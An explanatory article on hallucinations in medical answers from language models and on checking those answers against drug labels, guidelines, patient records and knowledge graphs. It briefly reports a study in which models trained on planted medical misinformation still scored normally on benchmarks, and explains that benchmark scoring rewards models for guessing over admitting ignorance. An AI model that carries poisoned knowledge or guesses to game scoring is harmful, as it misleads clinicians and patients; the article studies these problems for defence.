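# Checking Medical Answers from Language Models Against Trusted Sources

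## Hallucinations and why an outside check is added

A large language model is a computer program that writes answers by repeatedly predicting the next word, based on patterns learned from a vast body of text. Doctors use these models to look up treatments, summarise patient records and draft letters, and patients ask them about symptoms and drugs. Most of what the models write on medical questions is right, but some of it is false and sounds just as fluent and confident, so a reader who does not already know the answer will find it hard to tell which is which.

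One response is to leave the model unchanged and compare each answer with a source that medicine already trusts, such as a drug label, a clinical guideline or the patient's own record, before anyone acts on it. The part of the system that makes this comparison is called the checker. It is often a language model too, so it also makes mistakes. The case for adding a checker depends on the assumption that better models will not solve the problem by themselves, which needs testing.

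### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible-sounding statement by a language model that is false or has no support in any trusted source. A trusted source is a body of medical knowledge maintained by an accountable institution or expert group and used to check the model's answers.

Metformin is the standard first drug for type 2 diabetes. Its US label rules it out for patients whose estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter the blood, is below 30. If a model gave the cut-off as 20, its answer would still name the right drug, organ and test, and the number would be plausible. A doctor who relied on that answer could prescribe metformin to a patient with an eGFR of 25, in whom the drug may accumulate and, in rare cases, contribute to a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

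*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of answers to questions about European heart guidelines. Experts confirmed 59 hallucinations, of which 42.4% were wrong numeric thresholds, 23.7% misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation, and 10.2% were fabricated attributions, which the paper describes as the most dangerous kind. Roustan and Bastardot (2025) point out in *The Clinicians’ Guide to Large Language Models* that a model may also overstate how accurate a diagnostic test is, which could lead a doctor to rule out a disease using a test that often misses it.

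Researchers disagree on what counts as a hallucination. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) counts only errors that could alter a clinical decision. *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks* (Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2026) also counts answers that are irrelevant or depart from the instructions. The same model will therefore have a higher hallucination rate under the wider definition.

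For anyone building a check, it is more useful to classify errors by what they conflict with. If a patient's record gives an eGFR of 25 and the model's summary gives 52, the summary contradicts the text the model was given. If the model says that metformin is ruled out only below an eGFR of 20, it contradicts medical knowledge, regardless of what text it was given. In their systematic review, *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, Basu and Huynh (2026) call these errors input-conflicting and fact-conflicting, and add context-conflicting for an answer that contradicts itself. A summary can be faithful to the record and still be wrong if it copies a laboratory value that someone typed incorrectly. A model can also add a true fact that the record never mentions. A check against the record alone would pass the typing error and might flag the true fact.

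### How often current models hallucinate

Colelough and colleagues, at the US National Institutes of Health, had Llama-70B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, write a question and answer from each of a set of paragraphs in public-domain medical textbooks. Medically trained annotators then compared the results with the paragraphs. They found hallucinations in 1,090 of 5,543 items, or 19.7%, even though the model had the correct passage to work from. Almost all of the items, 98.8%, received the top mark for relevance to general practice, which the paper uses as its measure of plausibility, so plausibility did not show which items contained hallucinations. In a second experiment, in which models answered questions, the hallucination rate fell as model size increased, from 27.1% at one billion parameters to 9.3% at 70 billion. When asked to list every contraindication to metformin,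 six of eight models left out true ones or added unsupported ones.

Llama-70B-Instruct is well behind the best models of late 2026, but newer models still fabricate when the task is hard. In *RxScribe Bench* (2026), which tests models on reading Indian outpatient prescriptions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 fabricated 8.91% of the fields it filled in. Across the four models tested, most fabrications in the medication entries were in the drug's generic name, which the prescription never prints, so the model has to supply it from what it has learned.

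Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an evaluation of a tool that a seven-hospital health system uses to summarise patient records. The tool comes from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software. The evaluators built an automated hallucination detector that split each summary into single facts. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts in 671 summaries, or about seven per summary. Physicians agreed with the detector on 96.95% of the 295 facts in five test summaries, so the true rate could easily be a few points higher or lower.

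These percentages are not directly comparable, because the textbook figure counts whole items, the prescription figure counts fields and the hospital figure counts facts. A tool with a modest error rate per fact can still put an error in nearly every document. Error rates also change with the model and the prompt. On the difficult conversations in HealthBench, a set of health dialogues with scoring criteria written by physicians, OpenAI measured an error rate of 15.8% for GPT-4o and 1.6% for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* later reported a 71% fall in health responses with a flagged factual problem within two months of live use. Kim and colleagues found that the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on their medical tests rose from 87.6% to over 97% when the prompt told it to reason step by step. Most of the errors that remained across their models were failures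 of reasoning. Models specially trained on medical text did worse than general ones, with a median share of hallucination-free answers of 51.3% compared with 76.6%.

With rates falling this fast, a hospital might reasonably wait for the problem to disappear. Several papers argue that it cannot disappear.

### Whether hallucinations can be removed

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the broadest claim. To avoid the difficulty of saying what is true in the real world, it defines a formal world in which every question *s* has exactly one correct answer, *f*(*s*), where *f* is a function that a computer program could compute. A language model is also a computable function from questions to answers. It hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its answer differs from *f*(*s*) for at least one question *s*.

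The proof uses diagonalisation, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. It lists all the models in some set, at all stages of training, as *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, and all possible questions as *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂. The models' answers form a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each question. The proof then chooses correct answers that differ from those on the grid's diagonal, so the correct answer to *s*₀ is something other than what *h*₀ answered, the correct answer to *s*₁ is something other than what *h*₁ answered, and so on. Every model is in some row *k*, so it gets question *s*ₖ wrong.

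A small change to the argument gives each model infinitely many errors. Let the correct answer to each question *s*ᵢ differ from the answers of all the models from *h*₀ to *h*ᵢ. Model *h*ₖ is then wrong on *s*ₖ and on every question after it. The argument applies to any set of models that a program could list, and a single model is such a set, so the result covers any model that anyone could build. Xu and colleagues add the corollary that no language model can eliminate hallucination on its own, for instance by reasoning about its answer.

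The proof is valid, but it defines the truth in an unusual way, as whatever the models did not output. Medical facts, such as the kidney function threshold for metformin, are not established this way. The theorem shows that no model can be right about every computable function, but not that any model must be wrong about medicine. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain errors on problems within a model's computational reach. They also note that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering, and that the theorem about single models does not apply once a model receives information about the truth from a source other than training examples, such as a knowledge graph or a database. They consider this second approach promising but leave open whether it scales to real tasks.

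A language model can make infinitely many errors and still make them very rarely. Suppose the most common question makes up half of all questions asked, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on without end. A model that answers the first twenty correctly and all the rest incorrectly makes infinitely many errors, yet a user encounters one less than once in a million questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version of the theorem, in which every language model fails infinitely often against one fixed standard of acceptable answers, and argues that the probability of encountering such a failure can still be made negligible.

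*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a statistical lower bound on how often a calibrated base model must err about arbitrary facts. A base model has only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated, in the paper's sense, if the pieces of information to which it gives a certain probability turn up in natural text about that often. Arbitrary facts are those a reader cannot work out from a rule, such as what a named person ate for lunch last Tuesday or a named patient's eGFR.

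The reasoning runs as follows. Some true facts of this kind never made it into the training text. A calibrated model has to leave room for them, because new text will contain facts that the old text lacked. But the model cannot tell an unseen truth from an unseen falsehood, and for every truth there are a great many plausible falsehoods. Most of the probability that it sets aside for the unseen therefore goes to statements that are false. As for how much it sets aside, statisticians have long estimated the share of the unseen by the share of items seen exactly once, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. With MF for the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by *n*, the number of training documents, the bound holds with at least 99% probability:

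hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

If a million documents each contain one arbitrary fact, and 200,000 of those facts appear only once, MF is 0.20. With 100,000 plausible falsehoods for each truth, the third term is 0.003, and the last term is 0.007. If the model's miscalibration is 0.02, at least 17% of the claims of this kind that it generates will be false, even though every document it learned from was true. If further training raises miscalibration to 0.15, that minimum drops to 4%. Kalai and Vempala observe that later training stages do lower hallucination rates and worsen calibration in practice, and they warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

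The bound is not a reliable way to predict a product's error rate. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relation between single-appearance facts, miscalibration and hallucination in experiments. They drew conclusions only about its direction, because the size of each effect varied widely with the type of model, its capacity and the data. The bound also has little bearing on much of medicine. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to err on facts that appear more than once in its training data, and the kidney threshold for metformin appears in thousands of documents. The bound is more relevant to facts such as a side effect that appears in a single case report.

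Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, widened the analysis to include questions from a user and the reply "I don't know". They show that any base model can be used to classify statements as valid or invalid, by accepting those to which it gives a probability above some cut-off. The model's error rate when generating text is then at least about twice its misclassification rate, less small correction terms. Where no pattern separates true statements from false ones, the model classifies them badly and therefore also generates many errors. In their example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

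They then reject the conclusion, drawn by many readers, that language models must hallucinate. Anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by having it look up a fixed list of questions in a database, do arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise reply "I don't know". The bound still holds because such a system is badly calibrated as a predictor of text. It rules out a model that both matches the statistics of language and makes no errors.

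Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing that persists after training meant to stop it to the way models are tested. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with even a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined work this way. Developers who tune their models to such tests will end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With *t* at 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would then average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering and should decline, while one that is 95% sure would average half a point and should answer. Access to a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, because the scoring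 still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing.

Some newer tests do reward restraint. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual questions from several industries and academic fields, scores a wrong answer below a refusal. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. In the current results from Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gives the most correct answers, 79%, while two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters has the third-lowest rate, 8%. In an earlier round, a one-billion-parameter model had the lowest rate, 1%. A model that small can answer few questions correctly and can reach 1% only by declining nearly all the others, so it would be harmless but close to useless as a source of medical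 advice.

The theory therefore supports a weaker claim than the papers' titles suggest. A model that must answer every question will get some wrong, because no model knows everything, and a calibrated base model has a minimum error rate on rare facts that follow no rule. A model that may decline can push its error rate towards zero, but it will leave more questions unanswered, including some it would have got right. None of these theorems implies that a model must give a wrong threshold for metformin. The reasons to expect such errors for some time are practical. Doctors and patients want answers, developers compete to provide them, and models are imperfect at identifying what they do not know.

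### What an outside source adds

Kalai and Vempala find no statistical argument that a language model must contradict a text it is given, since anyone who has both the text and the output can compare them and discard the mistakes. An outside check tries to make other errors detectable in the same way. It replaces the question of whether a statement is true, which a model has to answer from memory, with the easier question of whether the statement agrees with a particular text. The source supplies the information needed to answer that question. A second language model with no source to consult would not add this information.

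Several sorts of source can play this part, and they settle different claims.

| Kind of source | What it holds | A claim it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | Standard names and codes for diseases, drugs and procedures | Glucophage is a brand of metformin |
| Knowledge graph | Facts stored as triplets of two concepts and the relation between them | Metformin may treat type 2 diabetes |
| Drug label or drug database | Approved uses, doses, contraindications and interactions | Metformin is ruled out below an eGFR of 30 |
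| Clinical guideline | Recommendations of an expert body, graded by strength | A patient with type 2 diabetes and heart failure should receive an SGLT2 inhibitor, a newer class of diabetes drug |
| Trial registry | Design and status of registered clinical trials | A trial of this drug at this dose took place |
| Patient record | Notes, test results and prescriptions for one person | This patient's latest eGFR was 25 |

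A system can use any of these sources before or after the model writes its answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program looks for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt so the model can use them in its answer. In a check afterwards, a checker splits the finished answer into atomic claims, the smallest self-contained statements that it can check separately. It then finds the part of the source relevant to each claim and compares the two.

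The answer "Metformin is safe for this patient, because her eGFR is 25 and the cut-off is 20" makes three atomic claims. A checker can look up her eGFR in her record and the cut-off on the drug label, but needs both sources to judge whether the drug is safe for her.

Supplying passages beforehand reduces errors, but the model may still misread the passages or add to them, and nothing in the finished answer shows where. The 19.7% that Colelough and colleagues measured came from a model that had the right paragraph in its prompt. Checking afterwards produces a judgement on each claim, which a clinician can inspect and a hospital can count. It takes time, and it cannot detect omissions because it covers only what the answer contains. The Epic tool drew on an average of 5.8% of the available notes. Every fact in one of its summaries could pass a check while the summary left out a serious allergy.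 Many systems both supply passages and check afterwards, sometimes with the same source, in which case a mistake in the source will carry into the answer and the check will miss it.

The evidence that outside sources help is broad but uneven. Basu and Huynh reviewed 44 studies published between January 2019 and April 2025. Eighteen evaluated retrieval-augmented generation, and those that gave figures reported 30 to 50% fewer hallucinations. Twelve used knowledge graphs, some to supply facts beforehand and some to verify the finished text. Hallucinations fell by 25 to 45% in these studies, with larger gains on factual questions than on reasoning questions. Having the model criticise its own answer brought improvements of 20 to 35%. Combinations generally did better than single methods, and one study that combined retrieval with a check of low-confidence statements reported a reduction of 40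 to 60%.

These are all relative reductions, so if a model errs in 20% of its answers and retrieval cuts its errors by half, it still errs in 10%. The studies are also weaker than the ranges imply. Basu and Huynh rated 11 of the 44 as high in quality, 26 as moderate and seven as low, and they did not pool the results because the studies measured different outcomes in different ways. Review by human experts has the highest figure, 85 to 95%, but Basu and Huynh describe it in one place as a reduction in hallucinations and in another as overall accuracy, which is a very different quantity. Their search also ended before the models now in use came out. It is fair to conclude that using trusted sources removes a good part of the errors but still leaves many, and the size of the effect in a given product is for its developer to measure.

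### Verdicts and the counting of errors

A checker compares a claim with the source and decides whether the source supports the claim, refutes it, or does not settle it. For example, a drug label that puts the eGFR cut-off for metformin at 30 supports the claim "metformin is ruled out below an eGFR of 30" and refutes the claim that the cut-off is 20. It does not settle the claim "patients prefer to take metformin in the evening", because it does not mention that preference. A claim that the source does not cover falls into a coverage gap. It may well be true, so a checker that treats such claims as refuted will reject many correct medical claims.

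Evaluating a checker requires knowing which claims are false, usually from expert judgments of a sample. Suppose experts judge 1,000 claims and find 100 false, and the checker either flags or passes each claim.

| | Claim is false | Claim is true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags the claim | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Checker lets it through | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of false claims that the checker flags (80 out of 100, or 80%). Specificity is the share of true claims that it lets through (810 out of 900, or 90%). Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false (80 out of 170, or 47%), so a clinician who looks into every flag will find that slightly more than half are false alarms. The miss rate among accepted claims is the share of claims passed by the checker that are false (20 out of 830, or 2.4%). Anyone writing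 a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, will need this last figure because it measures the errors that reach the clinician with the checker's approval.

Sensitivity and specificity describe the checker, but precision and the miss rate also depend on how often the underlying model errs. If the same checker is used with a better model, one that makes 20 false claims in 1,000, it flags 16 of the 20, along with 98 of the 980 true claims. Precision drops to 14%, or about six false alarms for each real error, and the miss rate falls to about 0.5%. The answers are safer but the warnings are less believable, even though the checker has not changed. A precision figure measured on last year's model therefore cannot be applied to this year's.

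The table has two rows for three verdicts, so the developer has to decide where to count the unsettled claims, and two developers with identical checkers could publish different numbers. Suppose that the source did not settle 60 of the 830 claims let through above, and that 10 of these were false and 50 true. Flagging all 60 would raise sensitivity from 80 to 90% and lower the miss rate among accepted claims from 2.4 to 1.3%. It would also lower precision from 47 to 39% and give clinicians 230 flags to review instead of 170.

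## Checking answers against a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triplets, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache". Basu and Huynh found three ways to use one against hallucinations. A system can retrieve facts from the graph before the model writes, use the graph's structure to guide the model's reasoning, or compare the finished text with the graph. Only the comparison checks the answer, and it works with any model because it needs only the text from the model.

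In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) built such a checker and tested it on language models they had trained on data containing planted medical misinformation. The corrupted models scored as well as clean ones on the benchmarks researchers routinely use for medical models, so those benchmarks would not have exposed the problem.

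### From a sentence to a verdict

The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes how the checker works and gives the sentence "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" as an example. A hemorrhagic stroke is a bleed in the brain, and aspirin makes blood clot less readily, so the sentence is true and the checker should accept it.

First, OpenAI's GPT-4 rewrites the text's medical content as triplets. GPT-4 is prompted to produce a small number of well-defined relationships and to leave out vague terms such as "a medication". The example becomes "aspirin, does not treat, hemorrhagic stroke". If GPT-4 omits or misreads a claim, the graph cannot correct the mistake.

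The checker then looks for the graph entries that match the three parts of the triplet. The wording often differs, so it compares embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, produced by a model that has learned to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Alber and colleagues used MedCPT, which turns each phrase into 768 numbers. MedCPT learned from records of which articles people opened after each search on PubMed, the US government's index of medical research. "Lung cancer" and "lung carcinoma" have similar embeddings, so the checker can match them even if the graph contains only the second. In the example, "aspirin" and "hemorrhagic stroke" match the concepts of the same names, and "does not treat" matches "may treat".

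Matching by meaning can also pick the wrong entry. Ischemic stroke, for example, has a similar name but is a different condition. A clot causes it, and doctors do prescribe aspirin for it. The checker therefore discards looser matches whenever the graph contains one that is exact within a set tolerance.

The candidate triplet is now "aspirin, may treat, hemorrhagic stroke", the opposite of the original sentence. This happens because medical graphs record few negative relations other than ones like "contraindicated in", and the embedding models tended to match a negative relation to its positive counterpart. The checker corrects for this by using spaCy, a standard language-processing program, to look for negation in the original relation, where it finds "does not".

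Finally, the checker looks up the candidate. The graph has no triplet linking aspirin to hemorrhagic stroke with "may treat", so the result is "false". Because the original relation was negative, the checker reverses the result to "true" and raises no flag. If the model had written that aspirin treats hemorrhagic stroke, the checker would have looked up the same candidate, kept the result "false" and flagged the passage.

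The reversal works only if the graph is complete. When a true relation is missing, the checker flags a correct statement of it and accepts a false statement denying it.

### Results with two different graphs

Alber and colleagues used BIOS, a graph that an algorithm compiled from PubMed abstracts and full-text articles. They removed synonyms and relied on the embeddings to match them. The resulting graph had 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets, or about 19 triplets per concept. BIOS can contain errors from the papers or from the extraction, and anyone who can edit the graph could change the verdicts.

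The checker caught 91.9% of harmful passages (its sensitivity), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision). It judged 78.1% of all passages correctly (its accuracy). It did worse on single triplets, with a sensitivity of 81.3% and an accuracy of 72.4%. A passage usually makes several claims, so the checker may miss a harmful passage on one triplet but still catch it on another.

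In the supplement, Alber and colleagues also report how much each part of the method contributed. Detecting negation raised precision on triplets from 79.7% to 82.4%. Preferring exact matches then raised sensitivity from 74.0% to 81.2% but lowered precision to 79.6%. A handwritten list of incompatible relations, under which a drug could not both treat a disease and be contraindicated in it, made almost no difference. They left the list out of the main experiments because nobody could maintain one for a graph with many kinds of relation.

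When Alber and colleagues tested true triplets drawn from the graph itself and false ones made by shuffling their parts, accuracy rose to 99.4%. Lookup is therefore nearly error-free when claims use the graph's own vocabulary and the graph contains every true claim. On real text, extracting the triplets by hand instead of with GPT-4 raised accuracy only from 72.4% to 77.8%, so GPT-4's extraction explains a small part of the shortfall. Much of the rest probably comes from true statements missing from BIOS.

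The choice of graph matters greatly. Alber and colleagues also tried the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), maintained by the US National Institutes of Health, which links equivalent terms from more than 200 medical vocabularies. UMLS is more authoritative than BIOS by most standards, but it captured only about 11% of the true, harmless relations. For example, it has no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that removes an inflamed appendix. A checker using UMLS would therefore flag the statement that appendectomy treats appendicitis and, because of the reversal, accept the statement that it does not.

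Sensitivity was higher with the UMLS (94.5%) than with BIOS, because a checker that flags almost everything will catch most of the harmful passages, but precision fell to 72.1%. The UMLS is a terminology built to establish that two names refer to the same thing, and its publisher's authority over names does not make it a good reference for treatments.

Alber and colleagues also tried three ways of making a corrupted model's answers safer without a checker. They told the model to keep to the best evidence and avoid harm, supplied the most relevant of 23 million PubMed abstracts, and trained a model further on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced harmful output. The researchers describe the experiments as rudimentary and note that their models had no training in following instructions or using supplied passages, so commercial models might respond differently. The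 tests were also small, with only nine different abstracts retrieved. The results are weak evidence against retrieval in general, and retrieval reduced hallucinations in most of the studies that Basu and Huynh reviewed.

### False alarms when errors are rare

Precision depends on how many of the passages are harmful, so the test's precision of 80.3%, which seems acceptable for clinical use because four out of five warnings would be justified, may not hold there. The study does not report what share of its test passages were harmful, but that share can be calculated from the published figures, as shown below.

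Let *h* be the share of test passages that were harmful. The checker caught 0.919*h* and missed 0.081*h*. At a precision of 0.803, each harmful passage caught comes with 0.245 false alarms, or 0.2255*h* in all. Misses and false alarms together must make up the 21.9% of passages that the checker judged wrongly:

0.081*h* + 0.2255*h* = 0.219

This gives *h* ≈ 0.715, so about 71% of the test passages were harmful. Harmless passages made up 28.5% of all passages, and false alarms made up 16.1%. The checker therefore flagged 56% of the harmless passages, so its specificity was about 44%.

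Suppose a hospital used the same checker on a model that writes harmful passages 2% of the time. That is close to the error rate of gpt-5-thinking on difficult health conversations, though the units differ. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 passages in each case.

| | Test conditions (71% harmful) | Hospital use (2% harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 657 | 18 |
| Harmful, let through | 58 | 2 |
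| Harmless, flagged | 161 | 553 |
| Harmless, let through | 124 | 427 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 3% |

Clinicians would have to review 571 flags to find 18 harmful passages. The check would still reduce the share of harmful passages from 2% beforehand to 0.4% of those accepted, but it would do this by rejecting more than half of what the model wrote. If 10% of passages were harmful, about 15% of the flags would be correct.

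The results for three other versions of the checker, one using UMLS and two using different embedding models, also imply that about 71% of passages were harmful, which makes the estimate more credible. The result for manual extraction instead implies that 50% were harmful and that specificity was 78%. Even with that higher specificity, about 8% of flags would be correct if 2% of passages were harmful, so the practical conclusion would be much the same.

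The high share of harmful passages also raises the F1 score, which is twice the product of precision and sensitivity divided by their sum. Alber and colleagues summarise their result as an F1 of 85.7%, but a program that flagged every passage would score 83% on this test set, because 71% of the passages are harmful. Planted misinformation is a demanding test of whether a checker can catch harm, but a poor way to estimate how often it will interrupt a clinician unnecessarily.

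### Missing triplets

Most of these false alarms arise from the rule that a claim is false if the graph does not contain it. That rule is valid only if the graph lists every true fact. When a collection of facts is incomplete, logicians use the open-world assumption, which treats a missing fact as unknown, not false. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, the field's most persistent semantic problem is treating a missing path in a graph as evidence that a claim is false.

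The same error can occur when the graph is complete but the checker receives only part of it. *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment using a large graph called PrimeKG. A language model used facts from the graph to judge whether relations, such as a drug's side effects, were real. When the system supplied at most 12 facts per question, the model accepted only 48.3% of the true relations. With complete lists it accepted 91.1%, while its rejection of false relations fell only from 95.3% to 91.4%. A typical drug in PrimeKG has 43 listed side effects, and the longest list has 338, so 12 facts usually left out the one in question. For side effects, the short list produced worse judgements than no list. A warning that the evidence might be incomplete helped with one type of question and made no difference to the others,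 so developers can't rely on a prompt to fix the problem.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, replaced the yes-or-no lookup with a graded score. Their system, FAITH, links the two concepts in a claim to the UMLS and finds the shortest path between them, which may run through other concepts. If it cannot match a concept, it labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score. Otherwise it calculates

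score = *S* ÷ *D*

Here *S* is the average similarity between the relations along the path and the relation in the claim, measured with embeddings. *D* adds up a penalty for every step. The penalty is larger if the step passes through a very general concept, and smaller if its relation often occurs together with the claimed one. Short paths of relevant relations therefore score higher than long paths through general concepts. Scores run from −1 to 1, and negative values suggest a contradiction.

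Twenty British clinicians rated answers to 16 medical questions. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.696 with FAITH's scores, compared with 0.081 for BLEU-4, a standard measure of how closely a text's wording follows a reference answer. Zhou and colleagues accepted indirect paths, set unmatched claims aside and mainly tested whether better answers received higher scores, which may explain why UMLS did better here than in the study by Alber and colleagues. Picking out individual errors was harder. When clinicians marked the most incorrect claim in an answer, FAITH identified it with a precision of 65% and a sensitivity of 59%. FAITH is therefore much more useful for comparing two models than for deciding whether to show a doctor a particular sentence.

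Another remedy is to let the graph decide only some claims. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) combines a graph with a text check, in which a language model estimates the probability that retrieved passages support a claim. The two complement each other. For the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections, the text check gave a probability of 0.93, because the retrieved passages did not mention Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness linked to aspirin in such children. The graph gave a support score of only 0.05, the combined score was 0.18, and the system correctly rejected the claim.

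Coverage affected the results here too. With a graph built for drug research, which covered 62.7% of the concept pairs in the claims, the share of claims that the system marked as contradicted rose from 29.2% to 34.2%. With BioPortal, a collection of medical vocabularies that covered 94.2% of the pairs, the share fell to 25.2%. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage, but they also scored the two graphs by different methods, which may account for part of it. They therefore let the graph change the text check's verdict only when the text check gives more than a 70% probability of support and the graph's score is below 0.3. These conditions held for 12.3% of the claims that the system could link to a graph. The rule limits the errors that a sparse graph can introduce, but it can only lower a claim's score, so it can't correct the text check when that check rejects a true claim.

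A graph can also be used to find evidence without deciding the verdict. Lin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Search Broadly, Seek Evidence on Both Sides, Decide Narrowly*, used graphs of events in patients' histories to look for evidence for and against a claim. A separate assessor saw only that evidence, without the graph's scores, and returned one of four verdicts: supported, conflicting, refuted or insufficient. When the researchers removed a necessary piece of evidence, the system never called the claim supported. The system is less likely than a lookup to treat a gap in the graph as a refutation, because a missing link only makes the evidence harder to find.

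### Dose, timing and conditions

Even a complete graph of simple triplets would miss many medical errors, because a triplet has no place for the details that make a statement right or wrong. The triplet "metformin, contraindicated in, kidney failure" does not include the eGFR cut-off of 30, so it does not contradict an answer that puts the cut-off at 20. A checker that reduced each claim to two concepts and a relation could not have detected most of the wrong thresholds and misstated recommendations in the audit of answers about European heart guidelines.

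Triplets can also leave out the conditions under which a fact holds. *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (Parekh, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of lisinopril, a common first treatment for high blood pressure that doctors must avoid in patients with narrowed arteries to both kidneys. If a model recommends lisinopril to such a patient, the extracted triplet may be "lisinopril, treats, hypertension", which is in the graph. The dangerous recommendation then passes the check because the triplet omits the narrowed arteries. Adding a triplet for the contraindication doesn't fully solve this, since nothing in the graph connects the two facts or marks amlodipine as the preferred drug for these patients.

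Parekh and colleagues therefore attach a list of conditions to each relation. Before the system uses the graph, a language model classifies each condition as satisfied, violated or unknown, based on the question. The system then ignores any relation with a violated condition. On 100 questions in which a patient's circumstances change the correct answer, it answered 82% correctly, compared with 57% when it ignored the conditions. The system writes answers rather than checking them, but a checker could use the same graph. It would need a stricter rule for missing information, because Parekh and colleagues keep a relation when a condition is unknown. Their system would still treat a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy as an option if the question did not mention whether the patient was pregnant.

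Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification*, handle missing information more cautiously. Their system, PharmGraph-Auditor, checks prescriptions and reports an information gap when the record lacks a patient detail needed for the check. It keeps dose limits and numeric conditions in ordinary database tables, where a program can find every rule that applies to a 70-year-old with a given kidney function. It keeps interactions, ingredients and drug classes in a linked graph, because checking them requires following a chain of relations. A language model divides the audit into tasks, but fixed rules write the database queries, so the model cannot invent a field or misstate a limit at that step. On real inpatient prescriptions, Zhu and colleagues report an F1 13.4% higher than a conventional rule-based system's.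 Of the graph methods described here, theirs is the best suited to catching a wrong metformin threshold.

In *ChronoMedKG*, Ahmed, Firoozbakht and colleagues (2026) built a graph that includes timing. They found that none of PrimeKG's four million relations records when in life or at what stage of a disease a finding appears, though the same symptom may indicate one disease at age 3 and another at 13. Their graph of 460,497 triplets can record, for example, that weakening of the heart muscle in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle disease, typically begins between the ages of 10 and 18. Each triplet links to a paper, and nearly all include a supporting quotation, so a clinician can inspect the evidence behind a verdict. Only 24.5% of the triplets include an age of onset.

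The measured accuracy of those ages depends on how strict the comparison is. Only 50.1% of the age ranges in ChronoMedKG fell within the range given in Orphadata, a database of rare diseases. Ahmed and colleagues put effective accuracy at 92.7% by also accepting differences that they judged clinically defensible, such as a neighbouring stage of life. A strict checker would wrongly flag many such differences, but one that accepted them would miss errors of a few years.

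*A multi-agent GraphRAG framework for pharmacotherapy safety verification* (Ryzhenko, Burlaka and colleagues, 2026) describes a knowledge graph that stores negative facts, such as "antibiotics, does not treat, viral infection". The graph also includes contraindications that apply only below a certain eGFR, and the severity and frequency of side effects. A checker could look up a negative claim in such a graph directly instead of inferring it from a missing relation, but someone would have to choose which of the countless negative facts in medicine to include. This graph has only 39 concepts and 37 relations. The system's average score for medical accuracy on 30 questions was 0.545, compared with 0.443 for ordinary retrieval.

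The strength of a recommendation remains the least developed of these additions. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*, built a graph from Chinese diabetes guidelines and gave every triplet a quality score:

*Q* = *λ* × structural score + (1 − *λ*) × evidence score

The structural score measures whether the triplet has the right form, for instance whether the treatment is a drug rather than a symptom. The evidence score combines agreement between several language models, support in the guideline text and human verification. The weight *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two scores. When the answering model received these scores and the source passages, the share of its answers that conflicted with the guidelines fell from 16.3% to 2.7%, and the share that omitted necessary knowledge fell from 16.3%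 to 5.3%.

The score measures how far to trust the extraction, not how strongly the guideline recommends the treatment. A weak recommendation that the models extracted perfectly would have a high *Q*, and an answer that presented it as a firm rule could still pass. But Hu and colleagues link each triplet to its source passage, where a checker could read the recommendation's original wording.

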